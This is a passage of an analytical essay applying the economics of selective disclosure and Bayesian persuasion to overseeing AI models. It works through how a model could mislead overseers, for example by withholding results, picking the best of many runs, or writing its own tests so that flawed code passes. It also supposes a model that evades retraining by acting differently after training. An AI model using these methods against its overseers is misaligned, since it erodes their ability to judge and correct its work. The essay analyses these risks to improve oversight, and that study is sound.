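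### Overseers who read silence as average

If the other conditions hold but half of overseers are naive, some models still withhold their evidence. Naive overseers draw no conclusion from silence and estimate 0.5, while the other half reason correctly. If a model has no information about which kind it faces, its expected estimate from staying silent is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (t ÷ 2), where t is the threshold below which models stay silent. Setting this equal to t gives t = 1/3, so models in the bottom third withhold their evidence. If a share n of overseers is naive, the threshold is n ÷ (1 + n). Even when only a tenth are naive, models below about 0.09 stay silent.

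The sceptical overseers are worse off too. They correctly estimate a silent model's quality at 1/6, but they can no longer tell a model with quality 0.3 from one with quality 0.01. If all overseers had been sceptical, nearly every model would have proved its quality. A model trained on a standard reward model's scores in effect faces the same mixture of trusting and sceptical overseers, because the reward model learns from the choices of many raters.

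The arithmetic is the same for an overseer who doesn't know that the evidence could exist. Someone who has never heard of a memory test won't notice when a report omits it, and will still assume average memory use, however suspicious they are in general. If half of overseers don't know about the test, models in the bottom third can again hide their results. A list of expected tests would help these overseers, but a warning to be more sceptical would not.

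### A few items from many

In the cases so far, silence has been noticeable. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Because the salesman has used all the available space, he does not appear to be hiding anything.

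*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on this game. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability and contains balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are marked A, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. The sender sees the urn's colour and the letters on N balls drawn from it, and can show the receiver up to a set number of those balls. The sender always wants the receiver to believe that the urn is red.

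If the sender always shows the best balls, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the urn is red:

| Balls drawn | Sender may show one ball and shows an A | Sender may show three balls and shows three As |
|---|---|---|
| Only as many as the sender may show | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A single A is good evidence when it is the only ball drawn. It is almost no evidence when the sender draws 50, because a sender with a yellow urn has a 99.5% chance of drawing at least one A. Showing three balls helps a lot when the sender has ten to choose from, but very little when the sender has 50.

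The number of items shown corresponds to an overseer's reading time, and the number of balls drawn corresponds to the number of attempts the model makes. Requiring every agent to submit three test results does not limit selection if the agent can run 50 tests, because it would have submitted three anyway. Farina and colleagues also assume that the receiver knows how many balls the sender drew, but an overseer often doesn't know how many tests a model ran.

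A receiver may learn more or less as the number of draws grows. According to Farina and colleagues, Fishman and Hagerty showed this in 1990 for a sender who can disclose one of several yes-or-no signals. With more signals, senders with bad news more often find something good to show, which makes good messages less reliable. But a poor message becomes more revealing, because only a sender with nothing better to show would send it. With three balls shown, the second effect is stronger at first. The correlation between the urn's colour and a rational receiver's guess rises from 0.70 with three draws to 0.85 with ten, then falls to 0.24 with 50.

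### When selection sharpens the evidence

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen worked out when selection helps an evaluator who expects it. In their model, the evaluator sees a number x = θ + ε, where θ is the true quality of the work, either high or low, and ε is noise. The evaluator must then accept or reject the work. They asked whether the evaluator decides better when x is one random result or the highest of k results.

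The answer depends on how much the highest of several noise terms varies. Suppose the noise is normal (a bell curve), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. The highest of ten draws averages 1.54, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. An evaluator who knows there were ten attempts can subtract 1.54 and get a more precise measurement than a single random result would give. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail. If a single draw has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24. The best result then often reflects an unusually large noise term, and selection makes the measurement less precise.

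The exact condition uses F(x), the probability that the noise is no larger than x. Selection helps every evaluator, however they weigh wrongly accepting against wrongly rejecting, if the function −log(−log F(x)) is convex, meaning that its graph bends upward. Normal noise meets this condition. Exponential noise has the opposite curvature, so selection always hurts. The Gumbel distribution falls between these cases because its graph is a straight line. Taking the best of several Gumbel draws shifts the result by a known amount and leaves its spread unchanged. A researcher who runs extra trials to pick the best one therefore spends resources without changing any decision, as long as the evaluator knows the number of trials.

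For some kinds of noise, the effect of selection depends on which error the evaluator is more concerned about. With uniform noise, where all values in a range are equally likely, selection helps evaluators who mainly want to avoid accepting bad work and can harm those who mainly want to avoid rejecting good work.

When results are normally distributed, a single result selected from an enormous number of attempts would reveal the true quality, though Di Tillio and colleagues note that this happens extremely slowly as the number of attempts grows. In the urn game, more draws make the selected result less informative, because both urns can produce the top grade and, with enough draws, every sender can show an A. Pass-or-fail tests have the same weakness if flawed work can sometimes pass.

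The benefit also depends on knowing k. Suppose an overseer sees a benchmark score with standard normal noise and thinks it equally likely to come from a single run or to be the best of ten. Because the overseer doesn't know whether to subtract 0 or 1.54, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.12, compared with 1 for a single honest run. Di Tillio and colleagues likewise find that uncertainty about the extent of selection tends to harm the evaluator. Even when the overseer knows k, the best run is a poor substitute for the full record. The average of all ten runs would have a standard deviation of 0.32, about half that of the best run.

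An evaluator who doesn't expect selection loses nothing from it in one narrow case, when the noise is symmetric, the evaluator has no initial leaning, and the researcher shows the better of exactly two results. The increase in wrong acceptances then equals the reduction in wrong rejections.

In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) tested a small version of the problem with people. A treatment is equally likely to work or fail at each of two sites. The researcher runs a trial at one site, and the evaluator sees the result and decides whether to accept the treatment for both. In some rounds, the researcher first secretly learns whether the treatment works at one of the sites, and can then run the trial there if it does or at the other site if it doesn't.

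| | Chance of a successful trial | Average effect after a success | Average effect after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher knows nothing in advance | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Researcher knows one site in advance | 75% | 0.67 | 0 |

A failed trial becomes conclusive when the researcher has inside knowledge, because it means that the treatment failed at both sites. If a rational evaluator must give up 0.4 to accept the treatment, letting the researcher select raises the evaluator's average gain from 0.175 to 0.2. If the evaluator must give up 0.6, selection lowers the average gain from 0.075 to 0.05.

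Evaluators in the experiment departed significantly from the rational strategy, but selection still helped and hurt them mostly at the costs the theory predicts. In theory, selection should sometimes hurt researchers too. At a cost of 0.7, for example, a rational evaluator would reject even a successful trial once selection was possible, because the average effect of such a trial would then be only 0.67. In practice, researchers gained from selection at every cost that Degan and colleagues tested.

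### Silence in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests unravelling with a simple guessing game. The sender learns a secret number and can show it to the receiver or say nothing. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

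In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) repeated the game with numbers from 1 to 5 and added a version with two secret numbers. In that version the sender could show both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each number separately. The 120 students, half in each version, kept the same role for 50 rounds and got no feedback. The second number was meant to help receivers, because seeing one number shown and the other left blank should make it more obvious that the blank one is low.

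| Secret number | Share of senders who showed it, one number | Share of senders who showed it, two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 92.9% |

If unravelling were complete, senders would show every number except perhaps 1. But in the one-number game, receivers guessed 2.25 on average when the sender stayed silent, although the hidden numbers averaged 1.79. Senders therefore gained by hiding a 1 or a 2 and showing anything higher, which is roughly what they did.

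Senders showed more of their low numbers when they had two. They told Farina and Leccese that they expected an average guess of 1.97 if they hid both numbers but only 1.75 if they hid one and showed the other. They thought showing just one would make receivers more suspicious than hiding both.

In the two-number game, receivers' average guess for hidden numbers was 2.58, higher than in the one-number game. Senders showed exactly one number in 37% of rounds, and in 87% of those cases the hidden number was no higher than the one they showed. Yet receivers thought it quite possible that the hidden number was the higher one. They seem to have treated the choice to show one number and the choice to hide the other as unrelated, although the same sender had made both.

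Senders in this experiment disclosed more only because they overestimated their audience, and they would have earned more by hiding more. A model trained on real ratings would be unlikely to keep making this mistake, so the experiment is not a good reason to expect extra disclosure from a trained model.

### Selection when nothing looks hidden

Farina and colleagues ran their urn experiment with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. Senders drew 10 balls, 50 balls, or only as many as they could show, which was either one or three. Receivers estimated the probability that the urn was red. Everyone played 30 rounds and learned after each one what colour the urn was and which balls the sender could have shown. The results come from the last 15 rounds, when people had had time to learn.

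When senders had no spare balls, they hid about a third of what they could have shown. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they used at least 95% of the space, mostly selecting which balls to show rather than leaving space empty.

Receivers partly understood this. When they saw an A that was the only ball drawn, they put the probability of a red urn at 0.82 on average, which is exactly right. When they saw an A from a sender who had 50 balls to choose from, their average fell to 0.64. It should have fallen to 0.50 if senders had always shown their best ball.

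Not all senders did that, so Farina and colleagues measured receivers' errors against the best possible response to what senders actually did. The table gives the average error in percentage points. A positive number means receivers were too confident that the urn was red.

| What the receiver saw | Sender could show one ball | Sender could show three balls |
|---|---|---|
| Every ball drawn | 5.0 | −3.3 |
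| No balls, when the sender could have shown all of them | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| The full number allowed, chosen from 10 | 11.6 | 4.7 |
| The full number allowed, chosen from 50 | 10.1 | 11.3 |

Errors about silence and errors about selected evidence were similar in size, although the 14.6 figure comes from only 39 cases. Selection caused more error overall because it happened far more often. A receiver who could see all the balls drawn faced silence only some of the time, while one who saw a few balls out of 50 faced selected evidence in nearly every round.

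Some senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, refused to mislead. When the urn was red, they showed their best balls like everyone else, but when it was yellow, they often showed their worst. They made up 17% of senders in the version with three balls out of 50. Their messages correlated much more strongly with the truth than those of the largest group (0.90 against 0.48), but they earned less, averaging 51 points per round against 65.

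Because of these senders, messages in that version carried more information than the theory predicts, but receivers failed to use the extra information. Guesses based on the messages could have had a correlation of 0.39 with the truth. The actual guesses had a correlation of only 0.15, below the 0.22 that the theory predicts for rational players.

The experiment suggests that training a model to behave like the deception-averse senders would help an overseer a great deal. But training on the overseer's approval encourages the model to select evidence, because it rewards whatever earns the most points, and selection earned the most in the experiment.

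Farina and colleagues also simulated a rule that forces senders to show the only ball they have drawn. The correlation between guesses and the truth stayed at 0.32 if receivers behaved as before, and rose to 0.34 if they became better at reading evidence they knew to be complete. The effect was small partly because the rule also stopped deception-averse senders from hiding a good ball when the urn was bad. With 10 or 50 balls, the rule would have had almost no effect, since senders were already showing as many as they could.

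### Why people neglect selection

One explanation, from Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), is that people reason from the evidence in front of them and don't think about the evidence they haven't seen. This would explain why receivers in the urn game gave too much weight to a well-chosen A. It is less clear whether it explains the two-number game, where the screen showed "No message" beside the disclosed number. Receivers could see that something was missing and still did not draw the right conclusion.

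Eyster and Rabin's *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005) explains the mistake differently. In their theory, people correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. In the example with quality from 0 to 1, a fully "cursed" overseer knows how many models stay silent but thinks good and bad ones are equally likely to do so, and therefore estimates a silent model's quality at 0.5. A partly cursed overseer's estimate is between 0.5 and the correct one.

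In Farina and Leccese's games, a receiver who ignored the sender's reasons for silence would guess 3, the average of the numbers from 1 to 5. The correct estimate was the true average of the hidden numbers. Receivers' average guess was about 38% of the way from the correct estimate to 3 in the one-number game, and about 63% of the way in the two-number game. These percentages are approximate partly because receivers had to guess whole numbers.

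Farina and colleagues explain their results by assuming a mix of receivers. Some reason correctly, while naive ones take selected evidence at face value and infer nothing from silence. This single assumption accounts for both kinds of error and fits the pattern of errors across the versions of the game.

Averages alone can't distinguish this mixture from cursed equilibrium. If every overseer gives half weight to the naive estimate and half to the correct one, models with quality below 1/3 stay silent, just as they do when half of overseers are fully naive. The difference matters when choosing overseers, because if only some people make the mistake, a developer could use trial questions to find those who don't. If everyone makes part of the mistake, picking the best people will help less, and the developer has to correct the estimates or change what overseers see.

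Farina and Leccese report that in Jin and colleagues' experiment, disclosure rose almost to the full amount when players got continuous feedback and switched between the two roles. But receivers in the urn game were still too optimistic in the second half of the experiment, even though the feedback after every round included the balls the sender had left out. Someone overseeing a model on a task they can't do themselves will often learn neither the right answer nor what the model left out.

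## How a fully rational overseer can still be steered

In the disclosure experiments, senders gained because receivers were not skeptical enough of silence and selected evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can gain by designing the test that produces the evidence, even when the receiver makes no mistakes and sees every result.

### The prosecutor's investigation

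In the economists' main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, and so convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start out believing that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, but the law requires a full report of the outcome. The economists describe this as committing to a signal structure, a rule that gives the probability of each report in each state of the world.

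Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best choice is less accurate:

| Defendant | Chance that the report points to guilt | Chance that the report points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 1 | 0 |
| Innocent | 3/7 | 4/7 |

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent. The report points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants is guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The other 40 are certainly innocent. The judge therefore convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

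When the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts. Without this assumption, the prosecutor could have the report indicate guilt for 29 innocent people instead of 30, which would raise the probability to about 0.51 and lose only one conviction.

The judge's beliefs average to the prior, as Bayes' rule requires (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The same fact protected an ideal RLHF rater who knew the policy, because that rater's feedback followed their estimate of the work's value. But the judge must make a yes-or-no decision, and the prosecutor cares only about how often the judge's belief reaches 0.5.

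The judge correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, so the verdicts are right 70% of the time. Acquitting everyone without any evidence would be right just as often. The investigation only changes the kind of error, because the judge now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

A coding agent that writes its own tests could do the same. Suppose 30% of its code is sound, and it writes a test suite that passes all the sound code and three sevenths of the flawed code. The overseer knows these rates, sees every result, and approves any code that is at least 50% likely to be sound. The overseer will then approve 60% of the agent's code. Demanding complete logs would not help, because the agent has hidden nothing.

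### Finding the sender's best test

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best signal structure from a graph. Let v(μ) be the sender's payoff when the receiver's belief is μ. For the prosecutor, v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. A signal structure splits the prior μ₀ into several possible beliefs, and Bayes' rule requires only that these average back to μ₀. The most the sender can get is therefore:

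V(μ₀) = max Σ τ(μ) v(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀

Here τ(μ) is the probability that the receiver ends up with belief μ. V is the lowest concave curve that never falls below v, like a string stretched over the top of it. Economists call this concavification. In the example, V rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5, so at the prior of 0.3 it equals 0.6, the share of defendants convicted.

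The sender gains from persuasion exactly when V is higher than v at the prior. If the payoff rises linearly with the receiver's belief, the two are equal and the sender gains nothing. A model rewarded in proportion to an overseer's stated probability would therefore have no reason to design misleading tests, as long as the overseer knew the signal structure and updated correctly.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender gets at least as much in this game as in any other form of communication with the same rational receiver. A prosecutor who could also hide results or make vague statements therefore couldn't do better than 60%. The receiver never does worse on average than with no evidence, because they could always ignore it.

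### A judge bound to a stricter rule

Now suppose the judge must follow a rule announced in advance: convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The original investigation would no longer produce any convictions. The prosecutor's best response is an investigation that still points to guilt for every guilty defendant but for only one in 21 innocent defendants. The probability of guilt after such a report is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/21) = 0.9. Convictions fall to 33% of defendants, and the judge is right 97% of the time.

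| Probability of guilt required | Share of defendants convicted | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 97% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

Accuracy improves because the judge commits to the rule, even though the judge starts with no more skill or information than before. If the prosecutor brings evidence that raises the probability of guilt to 0.7, the rule requires an acquittal, although a conviction would be right 70% of the time. A judge free to reconsider would convict. A prosecutor who expected this would go back to the original investigation, and accuracy would return to 70%.

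When the prosecutor responds in the best way, the judge is happy with both possible decisions, convicting at 0.9 and acquitting at 0. The rule works because the judge would acquit on weaker evidence, even if guilt seemed more likely than not. An overseer who sets a high bar for approving a model's work, but lowers it whenever the work seems more likely to be good than bad, loses this benefit.

A strict rule can also backfire if no available evidence is good enough to meet it. Suppose the best available test flags every guilty defendant but also 5% of innocent ones. A positive result then makes the probability of guilt 0.896, so under the 0.9 rule the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. Convicting only the defendants the test flags would be right 96.5% of the time. To choose the rule well, an overseer needs to know how good the model's evidence could be. *Information Bargaining*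 (2025) goes further by letting the receiver announce one response for senders who commit to a sufficiently informative signal structure and another for those who do not.

### Does a trained model commit?

The prosecutor benefits from committing in advance to a rule for what to report. Without this commitment, the prosecutor would report guilt in every case, so the judge would learn nothing from the reports and convict nobody. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe settings where commitment is realistic, such as medical trials whose designs researchers must register before they enrol patients.

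A deployed model resembles a committed sender in some ways. Its frozen weights fix the probability of each output for each input before it receives a task, and training optimised those weights for their average results over many tasks. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) builds on this similarity by using reinforcement learning to train a sender model, rewarding it for changing a receiver model's decisions in the sender's favour.

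In that set-up, however, the receiver's parameters stay fixed while the sender learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver would notice a change in the sender's rule and reinterpret every message, but a fixed receiver, like a fixed reward model in RLHF, would not. Training then pushes the model toward whatever report earns approval in each case, with no incentive to preserve the 40% of cases in which the prosecutor's investigation clears the defendant. Freezing the weights therefore commits a model to its rule after training, but training won't necessarily select the rule a committed sender would choose.

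Commitment can also come from the model's surroundings. If an agent writes a test suite that the overseer can read, and a separate system runs it and publishes the results, the agent can't change the outcome afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their analysis still holds if the sender can conceal the test result, provided the receiver knows which test the sender chose and can verify whatever the sender discloses. The receiver can then infer a bad result from silence, by the same unravelling as in Milgrom's argument. But the theory assumes that the sender chooses the test before learning the answer, and an agent may already know that its code is flawed when it writes the tests.

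Another difference, noted in AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a page of its alignment research agenda, is that training can change an AI model's goals in response to its behaviour, whereas the sender's goals are fixed in most economic models. A model that is aware of this may have an incentive to avoid being changed. If it follows one rule during training and another afterwards, an overseer can learn little from its training record about the rule it follows in use.

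### When the overseer cannot see the rule

The judge knows the signal structure, but an overseer can't read a model's policy from its weights. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) examines a receiver who sees only how often the sender uses each message. The sender can secretly switch to any other signal structure that leaves these frequencies unchanged.

The prosecutor's investigation passes this test. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of who is guilty, and every investigation that points to guilt 60% of the time yields the same number of convictions, so the prosecutor gains nothing by secretly switching to another. The same reasoning applies to a model that cares only about approval, but not to one that wants particular flawed work to get through. Such a model could keep its overall pass rate at 60% while passing flawed code and failing sound code. An overseer who monitored the pass rate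 would not notice, and one who understood the model's goal could no longer trust a pass.

An overseer might instead learn the rule from experience. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who infers it from repeated interactions. They give an upper bound on how much the sender loses relative to facing a receiver who knows the rule. The bound grows with the number of possible signals and shrinks as the receiver's best actions become more distinct. The sender therefore has reason to use a few clear signals. To infer the rule, the receiver must also find out what the true states were, which an overseer of a stronger model often cannot do.

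*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) considers a sender who announces a signal structure but, with some probability, sees the truth and chooses the message freely. The receiver can't tell whether this happened. In the prosecutor example, if the official investigation goes ahead as announced at least 57% of the time, the prosecutor can still get 60% convictions by announcing a more accurate investigation to offset the expected interference. Below 57%, convictions drop to zero, because even a perfect official investigation would leave the probability of guilt under 0.5 after a report of guilt.

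A less trustworthy sender can leave the receiver better off. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a national leader commissions a central bank report to attract investment from a firm. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can invest 0, 1 or 2. It invests 2 if the probability of a good economy is at least 0.75 and 0 if that probability is at most 0.25.

If the bank is fully independent, the report that serves the leader best is right three quarters of the time. It raises average investment from 1 to 1.5 but leaves the firm's expected profit at 0.25, the same as with no report. If the bank is independent only two thirds of the time, that report no longer persuades the firm to make a large investment, so the leader commissions a fully accurate one. Average investment is then 1.33, and the firm's profit rises to 0.33. If the bank is any less independent, the leader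 can't raise average investment above 1. Distrust can therefore force a sender to provide better evidence, but only while the sender can still persuade the receiver.

### Persuasion with private tests

A sender may not need commitment to steer a receiver. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, analyse a sender who runs tests in private and shows only some of the results. The receiver can verify those results but doesn't know how many tests the sender could run. An overseer who sees three passing checks is in a similar position.

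In one of their examples, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer adopts it only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.75. A committed seller could persuade the buyer two thirds of the time. Suppose instead that the seller runs tests privately and, after each one, has a 50% chance of being able to run another. The seller uses a test that good products always pass and bad products pass 20% of the time, repeats it as often as possible, and shows the buyer one pass if it gets any.

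Taken at face value, a pass means that the product is good with probability 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83. But a third of bad products eventually pass at least once, so the correct probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The buyer corrects for this selection and still adopts, because the seller expected the correction and used a strong enough test. The seller persuades the buyer two thirds of the time, the same rate as with full commitment. A buyer who accounts for selection gets the probability right, but the seller can still choose evidence that only just meets the buyer's standard.

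Arieli and Stewart prove that this works in general under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must be able to respond to unexpected evidence in a way the sender likes no better than any outcome of the original plan. The second condition always holds for a sender who wants the same thing in every state, such as a model whose only goal is approval. But in the product example, any chance that the seller can't run a test violates the first condition, and the seller can no longer get the full commitment payoff. The buyer would have to reject silent sellers, including some with good products, whereas under the ideal plan the buyer never rejects a good product.

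*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) identifies cases where private testing hurts the sender. The sender publicly commits to one test, may then run more in private, and chooses which extra results to show. It can't reach the commitment payoff if it would gain from selective disclosure after the ideal public test and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests are possible.

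The prosecutor has no reason to run further tests, because the judge already convicts after a report of guilt and is certain of innocence after a report of innocence. The national leader, however, would like to follow an unfavourable report with a second study and publish it only if it is favourable. A firm that suspects this will trust the published evidence less, so the leader can end up worse off for having the option.

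### States the overseer has not considered

In all these models, the receiver knows every possible state of the world. *Hide or Surprise?* (Galperti, 2015) drops this assumption. In its example, a lawyer wants a judge to order the largest possible refund for a client. The true damage is $0, $1, $2 or $3, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1. The judge believes that only $0 and $2 are possible, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and tries to order a refund equal to the damage. The lawyer must report the investigation's full outcome.

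If the evidence is inconsistent with both $0 and $2, the judge has to find a new theory. Bayes' rule can't say how, because the judge had given this event a probability of zero. Galperti assumes that the judge then adopts the lawyer's correct probabilities and updates them in the usual way. The lawyer's best investigation has four outcomes:

| Possible damage, given the evidence | Share of cases | What the judge concludes | Refund |
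|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| $0 or $2, equally likely | 30% | $0 or $2, equally likely | $2 |
| $1, with a tiny chance of $2 | 30% | $2 | $2 |
| $1 or $3, equally likely | 20% | $1 or $3, equally likely | $3 |

The average refund approaches $1.80, although the average damage is $1. In the third row, the lawyer is almost certain that the damage is $1, but the judge is certain that it is $2 because the judge considers no other explanation possible. In the fourth row, the lawyer surprises the judge because this makes a $3 refund possible. If the lawyer never did anything the judge's theory rules out, the average refund would be at most $1.60.

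The judge in the third row updates correctly on a complete report but doesn't meet the third requirement for a rational overseer, which is knowing what could have produced the evidence. Suppose an overseer thinks a strange result in a log can only be a harmless timing error. A model could present results that fit this explanation but almost always come from a type of sabotage the overseer has never heard of. Kamenica and Gentzkow's claim that evidence can't hurt a rational receiver on average doesn't apply here, because it assumes the receiver has the right list of possible states.

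### Different starting beliefs

An overseer may know all the possible states but assign them different probabilities than the model does. Galperti reports that Alonso and Câmara studied this case in 2013 and found that disagreement gives the sender more opportunities to gain from revealing information.

In the prosecutor example, suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and the prosecutor knows this, but the judge starts with a 0.4 probability of guilt. The prosecutor can choose an investigation that implicates two thirds of innocent defendants and still raises the judge's estimate to 0.5. Convictions rise to 77%, and the judge is right only 53% of the time, which is worse than with no evidence. If the judge starts at 0.2, the investigation can implicate only a quarter of innocent defendants. Convictions fall to 48%, and the judge is right 83% of the time. Too much doubt about guilt works like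 a stricter rule, with the same drawback when strong evidence isn't available.

To exploit these beliefs, the sender has to know them. Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2022) call this a strong assumption of the standard model. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) shows that a very small uncertainty about what the receiver wants usually leaves the sender almost as well off. Exceptions include a job candidate whose plan depends on a recruiter being exactly indifferent between two contracts. A model trained on thousands of approvals and rejections would probably learn its overseers' standards well enough to avoid larger mistakes about what they want.

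### Overseers who make mistakes

Real overseers also misjudge how much the evidence should change their minds. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) describe many such mistakes with a distortion function D, which turns the correct belief ν into the belief D(ν) that the receiver actually holds. The sender's best payoff can still be read from a graph, but of v(D(ν)) instead of v(ν).

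For example, a conservative judge might move only half as far from the prior as Bayes' rule requires. To move this judge from 0.3 to 0.5, the evidence has to justify a belief of 0.7. The prosecutor then needs a more accurate investigation, and the judge makes better decisions than a perfect Bayesian would. A judge who overreacts to evidence makes the prosecutor's job easier.

Another mistake is correlation neglect, or treating related pieces of evidence as independent. De Clippel and Zhang cite a result by Levy and colleagues that a sender with enough pieces of evidence can get almost any outcome it wants from a receiver who makes this mistake. For example, the prosecutor could present ten reports that all repeat one weak test.

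Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, consider a receiver who updates correctly but chooses erratically. This model, known as quantal response, applies the Boltzmann formula for raters in RLHF to the values of accepting and rejecting, with β again measuring reliability. They prove that if the sender wants acceptance regardless of the state, the sender's best signal structure reveals more information to a less reliable receiver. Evidence that barely favours acceptance would persuade such a receiver only half the time, so the sender has to make a stronger case.

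The table applies these models to the prosecutor example. In each row, the prosecutor chooses the best investigation for that judge.

| Judge | Share of defendants convicted | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct Bayesian | 60% | 70% |
| Moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires | 43% | 87% |
| Squares the true strength of the evidence | 76% | 54% |
| Treats ten copies of one result as independent | 94% | 36% |
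| Chooses erratically, β = 5 | 38% | 83% |
| Chooses very erratically, β = 1 | 41% | 66% |

When a sender only wants approval, an overseer's mistakes can improve their decisions if they make the overseer harder to convince, but do harm if they make the overseer easier to convince. Resistance helps only up to a point. A judge who updated their beliefs by less than about 29% of what Bayes' rule requires would acquit even after proof of guilt, and would be right 70% of the time. At β = 1, the judge gets good evidence but wastes much of it.

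de Clippel and Zhang find the same pattern in a model of shopping. Suppose a product's value to a buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and not buying is worth 0.6. A seller facing a rational buyer recommends every product worth more than 0.2, because these are worth 0.6 on average. The buyer follows the recommendation and gains nothing overall. If the buyer marks down every estimate by a quarter, the seller has to recommend only products worth more than 0.6, which are exactly the ones the buyer should want. A buyer who marked down estimates by more than 40% would never buy.

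These benefits depend on the sender adapting to the overseer. Suppose the prosecutor can only use one fixed test, which raises the probability of guilt to 0.65 when positive and proves innocence when negative. A Bayesian judge would be right 84% of the time. The conservative judge would put the probability of guilt at only 0.475 after a positive result, and so would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time.

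Conservatism also creates a weakness when evidence arrives in stages. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that releasing information step by step never helps a sender against a Bayesian receiver but often helps against receivers who update wrongly. After conclusive proof of innocence, the judge who updates only halfway still puts the probability of guilt at 0.15, so the prosecutor can order another investigation and try again. A model that can keep sending evidence would have the same opportunity.

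De Clippel and Zhang show that when the sender's preferences depend on the state, no rule among most of these updating rules, including Bayes' rule, is better for the sender than another in every situation. In one of their examples, an employee gathers information for a manager who may give a project to the employee or to a rival. The employee does better when the manager is slightly conservative, because the employee can then provide more accurate good news without leading the manager to choose the rival.

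Feng and colleagues find that a similar divide, based on whether the sender's preferences depend on the state, holds when the sender doesn't know how erratic the receiver is. If the sender always wants acceptance, the best plan of a certain type for a rational receiver guarantees at least half the best possible payoff. If the sender's preferences depend on the state, no plan guarantees any fixed share of that payoff. An overseer's mistakes may therefore be easier to predict and exploit for a model that always seeks approval than for one that seeks it only for particular flawed work.

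In its open questions for alignment, AISI asks how bounded rationality and errors affect Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. It also asks whether people who know that an AI model is trying to deceive them could make it reveal more by restricting the form of its messages. In the prosecutor example, a court could allow a single test and require that it wrongly implicate at most one in 21 innocent defendants. An ordinary judge with a conviction threshold of 0.5 would then be right 97% of the time. But the court would need to know the test's error rate, and an overseer may be unable to measure that rate for a test designed by a stronger model.

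## Whether opposing advocates bring out what one side omits

A court that cannot measure the error rate of the prosecutor's test could leave that job to the defence attorney. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave the classic economic argument for letting opponents correct each other. The argument applies even to an unsophisticated decision-maker who draws no conclusions from silence. One of the paper's results, as summarised in *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), is that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, in every state of the world, some sender wants that state to be known.

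### Two sides that hold all the evidence

In the earlier code example, each check passes with probability 0.9 if the code is sound and 0.5 if it is flawed. If eight of ten checks pass, the full record gives a probability of 0.82 that the code is sound. Two debaters have this record. One argues that the code is sound, the other that it is flawed, and the judge takes whatever they show at face value.

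1. The first debater shows three passes, and the judge's probability rises to 0.85.
2. The opponent shows the two failures, and it falls to 0.19.
3. The first debater shows the other five passes, and it settles at 0.82.

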